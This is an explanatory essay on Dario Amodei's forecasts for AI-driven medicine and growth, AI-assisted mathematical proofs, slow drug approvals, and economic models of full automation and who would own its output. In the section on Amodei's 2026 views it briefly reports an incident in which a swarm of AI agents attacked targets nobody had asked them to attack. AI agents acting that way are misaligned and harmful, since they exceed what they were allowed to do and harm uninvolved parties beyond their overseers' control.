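Amodei applies his argument about biology to mental illness too. He expects new drugs, tools that measure and alter the activity of individual neurons, insights from artificial neural networks, and better therapy, including an AI coach. He guesses that most conditions, such as depression, schizophrenia and addiction, would become curable, and that healthy people could have more moments of creativity, love and peace. He is less sure about conditions that may come from the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy. Mental health is one of the ends in VanderWeele's account of flourishing.

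He is less confident about growth in poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions get in the way. He hopes about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for incomes is 20% growth a year. Half of that would come from better economic decisions, with "AI finance ministers and central bankers" matching the 10% growth that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. The other half would come from new technologies spreading naturally, as mobile phones did in Africa.

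Amodei says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, growth of 20% a year gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, still slightly below China's income of about $13,000. If the 20% refers to the whole economy rather than to income per person, population growth of about 2.5% a year would reduce the ten-year figure to about $9,700.

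The scenario may also count some growth twice, because it adds another 10% for the spread of technology when East Asian economies grew so fast largely by adopting foreign technology. In the blog post *The AI Development Fallacy*, Schram (2024) objects that top-down development schemes have failed for decades, and that mobile phones did not create opportunity by themselves where people lacked education, infrastructure or political power. Amodei partly agrees, acknowledging that governments would have to choose to take the AI's advice and that automation could make it harder for poor countries to industrialise.

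He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because it can help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support it. Within democracies, AI might make court decisions more consistent and help people claim the public services they are legally entitled to. He is much less confident about these ideas than about biology, and says they may be "unrealistically utopian".

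Amodei has the fewest answers about work. He thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people can enjoy doing something difficult even if a machine does it better. He finds it harder to say how people will earn a living. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10% and may earn more. But he expects AI eventually to do everything so cheaply that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He thinks a universal basic income would probably be only a small part of the solution.

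### Mathematics has moved faster than medicine

If Amodei's framework is right, AI should advance first in mathematics, because it needs no cells, patients or particle accelerators. This has happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, and that independent mathematicians had checked it by the next day. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of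 fluid flow, in September.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for the proof from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in Romero (2026), *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't understand why.

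No AI-designed medicine has had comparable success. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as such a drug is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The tracker also gives the FDA's figures for how many drugs pass each stage of trials: about 70% in phase 1, 33% in phase 2 and 25 to 30% in phase 3. At these rates, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

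Four of Amodei's five limits help to explain the gap; physical laws have mattered little so far in either field.

| Limit | Proving a theorem | Developing a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Computing time | Months of animal tests, then years of trials |
| Data | Axioms and earlier theorems | Noisy measurements from patients who differ |
| Complexity | Some problems may be out of reach, but a checked proof is certain | Even a well-understood drug can have unexpected effects |
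| People | Anyone can run the proof checker | Volunteers, doctors and regulators must all take part |

Amodei's figures for drug trials have become less favourable to his forecast. In 2024 he supposed that a very effective drug could get through trials in about a year, which would leave time for "a few tries" within the decade. In his 2026 policy essay, he writes that drugs typically take 7 to 8 years to pass through the American or European system. Three tries in a row would take 3 years at the faster pace and more than 20 at the usual one. He warns that without reform, AI will "jam or overload" the system with new drugs.

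Amodei wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions of safe doses and toxic effects. He also proposes greater use of surrogate endpoints, early signs that stand in for a later result such as survival. Surrogates save time but can mislead. Doctors once took it as a good sign when a drug suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but when researchers tested such drugs in the late 1980s, patients who took them were more likely to die than those who did not. It is also unclear how soon reform will come. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the FDA's leaders has made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain.

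The lack of approved drugs does not refute Amodei, because the drugs now reaching the end of trials come from much weaker AI systems. In 2024 he said that an aggressive timeline would complete his list in 7 to 12 years, or 2031 to 2036. He gave the same range in September 2026, when he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. People in the industry are more sceptical. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, welcomes this year's surge in funding but says of the idea that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, "It's just not going to happen". Phase 2 trials, where researchers first look for signs that a drug works, will provide an earlier test than approvals. A third of drugs usually pass this phase, and the test is whether drugs from newer systems pass much more often.

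### Diminishing returns to intelligence

A deeper objection is that being smarter may stop helping. The economist Noah Smith collects several versions of this objection on his blog, Noahpinion. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, compares becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder, because a nearly perfect sphere can get only slightly rounder. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important tasks, such as predicting elections, depend so much on chance that trained people already perform near the limit. Clifford Sosin adds that a better reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". He expects AI to excel at mathematics and coding, where the facts behave regularly, so the Riemann proof does not count against his version of the objection.

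Smith replies that AI could transform production without being much smarter than people. Companies can make more copies of it by building data centres, whereas the supply of human minds depends on birth rates. It could also record and improve the small tricks that skilled workers use but can't explain, like those behind the precision mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. And it may find patterns in nature that are too complicated for people to grasp, as it did with language.

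The objection is weaker against Amodei's forecast than against one that relies on ever-higher intelligence. His forecast assumes AI that matches the best scientists, works faster than they do, and runs in far greater numbers. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complains that he gives no argument for why AI would stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks that other limits will matter more and more. Sosin's point about facts is harder to answer, because a million copies of a brilliant biologist would still need experiments. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly people and machines can build and run laboratories.

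### What Amodei changed in 2026

In 2024 Amodei explained why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. He worried that AI companies can "come off like propagandists" when they discuss them, and thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time promoting one's own business. He wrote that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched developed countries and did little for the rest. He was more hopeful about access within rich countries, because markets usually make technology cheaper and voters would demand highly effective treatments. He admitted that inequality of wealth was a harder problem.

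By January 2026 Amodei was more worried about both propaganda and distribution. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns that an AI agent that knew a person for years could be used to shape all of that person's opinions, and he includes AI companies among those that might misuse this power. He repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also doubts that people could rely on doing the work where machines outperform them least, since trading with them might not be worthwhile for an AI thousands of times more productive. He presents the 20% growth rate less cautiously than before, recalling his suggestion that sustained growth of 10 to 20% may be possible without mentioning that the 20% rate was a dream scenario for poor countries.

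He changed his position most on how fast AI should advance. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that, in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November, he still rejected a full pause but called for laws that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself.

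Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself. When Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A shared limit on the pace of development could protect the company's lead as well as the public. This does not make Amodei's reasons wrong, but it strengthens the case for having governments set the limits.

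A slower pace would also mean more deaths if it delayed cures. Amodei has in mind an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Treatments might be delayed by less than that if drugs are already waiting for trials that take seven or eight years. But if shortening the trials depends on better AI, patients could wait the full year or two longer.

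## Economic models in which machines can do all work

Amodei suggests that AI could make economies grow by 10 to 20% a year, but he has no formal model of where the growth would come from or how it would affect wages. Economists have built several such models, with forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over a decade to a world economy that doubles every two or three years. They disagree mostly about how easily machines can replace people and how many tasks machines will take over.

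### Complements and substitutes

A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output for any amounts of its inputs. A standard version has two inputs:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, computers and buildings), L is labour, and a is the weight given to capital. The exponent r determines how easily capital can replace labour. When r is below zero, the two are complements, like lorries and drivers, and each is of little use without the other. When r is above zero, they are substitutes, and at r = 1 a machine can do everything a worker does.

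Suppose a = 0.5, L = 1, and capital rises from 1 to 100. Output starts at 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1 − r), so it starts at 0.5 for any value of r.

With r = −1, output rises only to 1 ÷ (0.5/100 + 0.5) ≈ 1.98. The wage rises to 0.5 × 1.98² ≈ 1.96, and workers receive 99% of everything the economy produces. With r = 1, output rises to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 = 50.5, but the wage stays at 0.5 and labour's share falls to about 1%. Values in between give very different results:

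| r | Capital and labour are | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Complements | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 0 (as a limit) | On the borderline | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | Imperfect substitutes | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| 1 | Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

With r = −1, the economy never reaches abundance, because scarce labour keeps output from passing 2 however many machines there are. That scarcity is also why workers are well paid. With r = 1, output is fifty times its starting level, but a worker who owns no capital can buy exactly what they could at the start. Between these two values of r, abundance and good pay can go together. At r = 0.5, the wage is five and a half times its starting level, even though labour's share of income has fallen to 9%.

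A falling labour share is therefore a poor guide to wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also find that wages are highest at a certain labour share, so wages would fall if the share dropped below that level.

Today's economy is near the top of the table. According to Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), capital does not yet replace labour easily enough to put r above zero. Growth has instead come from technology that has made workers in the developed world about 2% more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution. AGI could move the economy towards the bottom of the table.

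### When machines can build machines

The example took the extra capital as given, but if machines are perfect substitutes for people, they can also produce more machines. Suppose a machine makes goods worth half its own cost each year and owners reinvest 40% of output. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year, before wear and tear, and a shortage of workers never slows this growth. If engineers also keep making the machines more productive, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would by itself greatly raise growth and drive labour's share towards zero.

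This could happen even if robots stayed expensive. As long as someone can build a machine that does all work, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying.

Such growth may be possible even though land and minerals are limited, because natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. If that share stayed at 5% and machines did everything else, the economy would grow at twenty times the rate of technological progress (1 ÷ 0.05). With capital's present share of about a third, it grows at one and a half times that rate. Technological progress of 1% a year would therefore give growth of 20% instead of 1.5%. This assumes people can find ways to use less land and fewer minerals per unit of output. If they could not, the owners of natural resources would take an ever larger share of income, and growth would eventually stall.

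Wages are much harder to predict. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once there is enough capital for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, the total pay of existing workers rises, though workers in some occupations earn less.

Robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from workers' tools. Suppose investors can buy either robots or tools for people to work with. When robots improve, investors buy more robots and fewer tools, so each worker produces less. If tools earn a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages rise only when workers' productivity grows at least half as fast as the robots'. If workers' productivity grew at its historical 2% a year, wages would fall once robots improved by more than 4% a year. Scarce land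 lowers wages further, because the machines need it too. If machines can replace people perfectly and all technical progress goes into machines, wages fall towards zero.

People might still be paid for work that customers want a person to do. Korinek's suggestions include childcare, sport, religious services and deciding which values AI systems should follow. He and Trammell note that spending on horses and sailboats never fell to zero after engines arrived. This offers limited reassurance, since far fewer horses work now than a century ago.

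### Automating research alone

AI may take over research before it takes over building sites and hospitals. A widely used model of research has this form:

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The larger β is, the harder each advance makes it to find the next one. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.

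If machines did the research while production still needed people, better technology would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more machine researchers to improve technology further. This loop can sustain growth without a growing population only if λ is at least as large as β. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that λ is about a third of β for the American economy as a whole, so each round of the loop would bring a smaller gain than the one before. With the population growing by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

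Automating research could cause a large temporary boost in economic growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

The loop also looks much stronger within computing. The ratio of λ to β is about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If the ratio stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The paper adds that automation has not yet raised the productivity of AI research enough to start this acceleration, though newer systems are probably getting close.

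However, other bottlenecks are quite likely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running the models. Trammell and Korinek add that much useful knowledge comes from doing things in the real economy, so even a vast number of AI researchers as capable as Einstein might run out of information to work on. A lack of profit could also be a bottleneck, because a company invests in an invention expecting to stay ahead of its rivals for a while. If new inventions arrived every week, few would earn back their cost.

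Automating research may therefore matter most as a way to automate production sooner. If machines could do both research and production, most versions of the model give hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising with output until output becomes infinite on a definite date. No real economy could produce infinite output, so a more realistic reading is that growth would accelerate until something ran short.

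### Wages tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, if it has enough computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from accessory work, which does not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Accessory work might include crafts, fine dining and academic economics.

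1. The supply of human labour is fixed, so people alone cannot expand any kind of bottleneck work indefinitely. Compute eventually does all of it, sometimes alongside people, while some accessory work may be left to people.
2. A worker is then worth the compute that they save. If renting enough compute to replace an accountant costs $20,000 a year, no employer will pay an accountant more than that, however rich the economy becomes.
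3. Total output depends on the sum of all compute and all human labour, with labour measured by the compute it would take to replace it. Human labour stays constant, so the economy grows as fast as compute does.
4. Wages stop growing while output continues to rise, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Workers who do only accessory work earn even less than it would cost to replace them with machines. Machines don't do that work because so many people are available to do it.

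Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AGI and earn what they used to. Individual workers could still earn less even if the total rose, and he concedes that the argument fails if AGI uses up a finite resource that workers also need. Land is such a resource in Trammell and Korinek's case of scarce land. People in the AGI-free zone would have to outbid the owners of data centres for land to grow food.

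How the economy reaches this outcome also matters to workers. If AGI can do most jobs but compute is scarce, machines take over gradually and wages adjust in small steps. If compute is plentiful and inventions come one at a time, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly when machines become able to do the last of its tasks. Meanwhile, people whose jobs are hard to automate could temporarily earn huge sums.

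Estimates of the compute needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of about a thousand, which makes it uncertain how soon compute could replace people. Trammell and Korinek assume that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in their figure of 10 million virtual researchers. Restrepo cites estimates as high as 10¹⁸, and at that rate the same chips could run only 10,000 virtual researchers.

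In Restrepo's model, automating science makes growth faster but not explosive. If λ is 1 and β is 3, an economy whose compute grows by 30% a year would grow by 40% a year (0.3 × (1 + 1/3)). Growth doesn't accelerate further because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Trammell and Korinek allow output to be invested in more machines, which is why growth explodes in many of their scenarios. Restrepo's conclusion therefore holds only if something other than money limits how fast companies can build chips and power stations.

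### The case for 30% growth

"Explosive growth" usually means that the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30% a year, output would double every 2.6 years and rise nearly fourteenfold in a decade. The threshold comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy.

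World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the loop, and growth levelled off. Davidson argues that AI workers could restore the loop, because an economy can use extra output to make more of them.

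Davidson acknowledges that the ancient figures are unreliable. A simple curve fitted to them reaches infinite output by 2047. In the survey he cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, though nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI. He puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at "> 10%" in his conclusion and about 30% in an appendix.

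Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. Besides the idea loop, they consider how fast an economy could add AI workers without new technology. They estimate that the compute to match one human worker costs about $15,000, and that at this price an economy would grow by more than 30% a year if it saved at least a fifth of its income, as many countries already do. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that matching a worker takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it took ten times as many, explosive growth would look unlikely at 2023 prices.

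Their third argument is that even incomplete automation could raise output enormously. Suppose tasks are complements with r = −1, people still do a share f of them, and machines do the rest almost for free. Everyone moves to the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of 1/f². If people still do 10% of tasks, output rises a hundredfold. That would be explosive growth if it happened over ten or fifteen years, but not if it took fifty.

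Of the objections to explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation, scarce resources and slow automation most seriously, but they think each is unlikely to prevent it. They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth is about as likely as not before the century ends.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that these results are close to a mathematical trick, because explosive growth follows almost automatically once a model lets output create more workers, who create more output. It argues that the returns to research are unlikely to persist far outside the range economists have observed, and notes that even the rich have only 24 hours a day to consume things. The doubt about research is reasonable, but the point about time is weaker, because billions of people are nowhere near that limit and a tenfold rise in their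 consumption would be a historic change.

### How far bottlenecks hold growth back

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) estimates how much extra intelligence would speed up research, a question Amodei also asked. He divides research into tasks that are complements, again with r = −1, which is close to the typical value found in an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would move only 2.25 times as fast, because the human tasks would still limit its speed. AI could not do all of those machine tasks, since it cannot replace a telescope or a particle accelerator. If it could do half of them, research would move 1.44 times as fast.

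Research speeds up far more when machines also take over tasks that people do now. The upper limits below are for infinitely productive machines.

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed of research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones and growth optimists such as Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same formula. Jones gets 2.25 because people account for two-thirds of research spending (1 ÷ (2/3)² = 2.25), while Erdil and Besiroglu get 100 because they assume that people keep only a tenth of tasks. They disagree more about how many tasks will be left to people than about how economies work. Jones adds that bottlenecks occur both within each field of research and in the economy as a whole, where the slowest industries hold back the rest. He also thinks a much smaller change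 would be worth having. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be about fifty times today's.

Bottlenecks help to explain why past automation never caused an explosion in growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that capital's productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. A summary of a talk on the paper (Markus' Academy, 2026) reports that automation accounts for around half of past growth. But as machines make a task cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Software is about 2% of American output, so with other inputs unchanged, even an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

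The paper's forecasts depend heavily on its assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a draft in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the paper's scenario of 13% annual growth by 2040 is too low, because automation will come sooner than the scenario assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the paper with work by Davidson and colleagues, who find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Bottlenecks also don't protect against harm. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that someone who uses AI to break a single weak link, such as the financial system, could do great damage.

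Whether AGI would bring full automation depends on how AGI is defined. If an AI matched people at every cognitive task, people or machines would still have to do physical work such as laying bricks and lifting patients. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), uses this distinction to model an economy with an intelligence sector, whose work can be done remotely, and a physical sector. Better AI can improve lesson plans, for example, but a class of small children still needs a room and a teacher.

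If the two sectors are complements, extra intelligence helps less and less, however fast AI improves. In the main simulation, wages first rise because AI makes the economy more productive, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and then level off. The paper suggests investing in physical capital so that people who leave office work have good equipment to use.

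The model's weak point is its assumption that the physical sector changes slowly. The levelling-off depends on holding physical capital and labour fixed, and the figure for how easily the two sectors can replace each other comes from a study of capital and labour in manufacturing. If AI learned to design and run good robots, the physical sector would grow too. The model is therefore more convincing for the first years after AGI than for the long run.

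Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, makes the smallest estimate, partly because he considers only ten years and AI much weaker than AGI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates that within a decade AI will profitably take over or assist with about 4.6% of tasks and cut the costs of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole ten years. He suspects even this is too high, because the studies behind it looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

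Acemoglu's method is sound for modest changes, but AI has improved a lot since those studies. If AI cut costs by 14% on half of all tasks, the same multiplication would give a gain of about 7%, which is large for a decade but far from explosive growth. The method cannot capture explosive growth because it leaves out machines that build machines and AI that speeds up research.

### Productivity in late 2026

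The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War. Trammell and Korinek searched data up to 2025 for other early signs of explosive growth, including a jump in information technology's share of the capital stock and a sharp rise in capital's share of income, and found none.

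One would expect AI's effects to appear first in software. In a 2026 study summarised by the MIT Sloan business school, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Benjamin Jones's argument implies this pattern. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else in making a release took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough, since 180% is the study's highest figure for coding. Part of the gain may also have gone into better or larger releases, which a count of releases would not measure.

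Official statistics could also be understating productivity. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites research on the "productivity J-curve". When a major technology arrives, companies spend heavily on retraining staff and reorganising work. Statisticians count the hours this takes but not most of the value it creates, so measured productivity is too low at first and catches up later.

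The figures show that explosive growth has not begun, and that fast progress in one activity can add much less to the finished product. They cannot show whether growth would explode after full automation, because growth starts slowly even in the optimists' models. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example with r = −1, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. An economy heading for explosive growth could therefore look the same for years as one held back by a few tasks that are hard to automate.

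Optimists can use this to explain away any disappointing number, so it would help to track measures that should change earlier. One is the share of whole jobs, including testing, deliveries and repairs, that machines complete without help. Another is whether robots become cheap enough to use for building more robots. If both rise quickly and productivity still grows by 2% a year, the case for explosive growth will be much weaker.

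## Who would own the output: "Capital in the 22nd Century" and its critics

In several models of full automation, nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the machines, the data centres and the land. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and economists on his podcast, conclude that "approximately everything" would eventually belong to the people who are richest when machines take over the work, or to their heirs, unless governments agree on a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital.

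### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

The title "Capital in the 22nd Century" refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy redistribution interrupt it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns, partly because they can afford better managers. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns.

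Trammell and Patel accept both observations but deny that inequality grew without limit as a result. As long as machines need workers, extra capital lowers the return on all capital and raises wages. They compare this to a desert where a few people own the oases. An owner who digs another well earns more, but if all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that the owners together earn less than before, while everyone else gains.

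The same thing can happen with any kind of capital. If $100 billion of capital earns 6%, its owners receive $6 billion a year. If they double their capital and the return falls to 2.5%, they receive only $5 billion. If the return instead falls only to 5%, they receive $10 billion, and the spiral that Piketty described could begin.

Most of the evidence suggests that returns have fallen steeply enough to prevent the spiral. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Among advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which makes sense only if labour is what limits production. If capital could grow without workers, each invention would have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in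 the leading economies has been steady for centuries.

Piketty's main evidence came from Britain and France, which both had unusually little capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century. Capital's share of income dipped in that period, when it should have risen. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the pattern reverses after allowing for depreciation and leaving out housing.

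### What full automation would change

Full automation would remove this correction, because robots that need no workers stay useful no matter how many are built. In January 2026 Trammell and Patel clarified that some people might still work, even for very high wages. Their argument requires only that capital is abundant and that machines can make a close substitute for every good and service.

The distribution of income would come to resemble the distribution of capital, which is far less equal.

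| What the Gini coefficient measures | Value |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Income in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public companies' shares | Over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation (an illustration) | 0.95 |

Trammell and Patel first gave a wealth coefficient of 0.83, but corrected it after the UBS bank report containing that figure disappeared from the web. If everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to go higher because poorer people own capital that would gain less. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their homes. Ordinary houses don't help build robots or run data centres, so company shares would gain much more. The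 wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of household-owned shares, while the poorest half own 1%.

The figure of 0.95 is a guess, not a model's result. Trammell and Patel may also be too pessimistic about houses. They expect living near other people to add less to a home's value, but a good site in a popular city is a positional good, and people might bid more for it once they no longer had to live near work. Measures of wealth also usually leave out future public pensions, which make up much of what poorer Americans can count on. But taxes on wages pay for most of those pensions, so they would need new funding.

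### Labour's share in 2026

Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, down from nearly 60% around 1970. Trammell and Patel note a similar change in the nonfarm business sector, where capital's share has risen to as much as 44%. Capital's share in developed countries has historically been between 20% and 40%.

AI is only one possible cause, and most of the decline came before it could do much office work. Economists have blamed competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies with few staff.

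Employees' share of income also depends on how statisticians measure income. Gross domestic income includes tariffs and sales taxes, depreciation, and the earnings of the self-employed, none of which count as employee pay. The United States' higher tariffs in 2025 therefore reduce employees' share even if no machine replaces anyone. The AI boom could have the same effect, because chips lose value quickly and add to depreciation. Chipmakers' profits from a chip shortage would also lower the share, but those profits might not last.

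The return on capital would be a better test of whether machines are starting to replace workers as Trammell and Patel describe. If companies kept adding machines and the return fell, capital and labour would still be complements. If the return held up while labour's share kept falling, their scenario would look much more likely.

### How fortunes would compound

After automation, inequality would settle at some high level if everyone paid the same tax rate, had no sudden losses, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to differ from person to person.

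Suppose two people each start with $1 million, and their only income is the return on it. One saves 20% of that income and the other saves 50%. The last row of the table shows what happens if the person who saves more also earns a higher return.

| Saving and return | Wealth after 50 years | Wealth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 20%, earns 10% | $2.7 million | $7.2 million |
| Saves 50%, earns 10% | $11.5 million | $132 million |
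| Saves 50%, earns 12% | $18.4 million | $339 million |

After a century, the thriftier person is 18 times as rich as the other, or 47 times as rich with the higher return. Today a person who spends too much can still earn a wage, and saving by the rich pushes down returns, but neither would limit the gap after full automation. The spending of the person who saves less still rises from $80,000 a year to about $580,000, while someone who starts with no wealth still has none.

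The rich earn higher returns partly because checking whether a company is sound costs about the same for a small investment as for a large one. Small investors also cannot buy shares in most private companies, where the fastest growth often happens. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to intangible assets such as secret technology, which outsiders find hard to value. AI could help by making companies easier to value or by pooling small savings, but they doubt it would close the gap in returns. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would let small investors in, but only after its private backers had made large gains.

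New companies now break up old fortunes to some extent, because their founders and early employees were often not rich before. This would stop if investor-owned AI systems started the companies instead.

Inheritance would also matter more. Most people now build wealth by saving part of their wages for retirement. Without wages, children would depend on what their parents gave them, and if parents lived much longer and kept their money until they died, many people would be poor for most of their lives and rich only at the end. Because an heir who spent the family fortune could never earn it back, families would have a strong reason to put wealth into trusts that limit spending. Charitable foundations could grow too, because American law generally requires them to spend only 5% of their assets a year, and their returns could be many times higher.

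How much risk people took would also affect who ended up with the most wealth. The Kelly rule is a formula for choosing how much to invest so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time. The best stake is 20% of one's wealth, which typically makes that wealth grow by about 2% per bet. Someone who stakes half of their wealth each time typically loses about 3% per bet, even though the odds are favourable. If people had the same opportunities and saved at the same rate, those who invested roughly by the Kelly rule would eventually own almost everything.

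### Whether poor countries could still catch up

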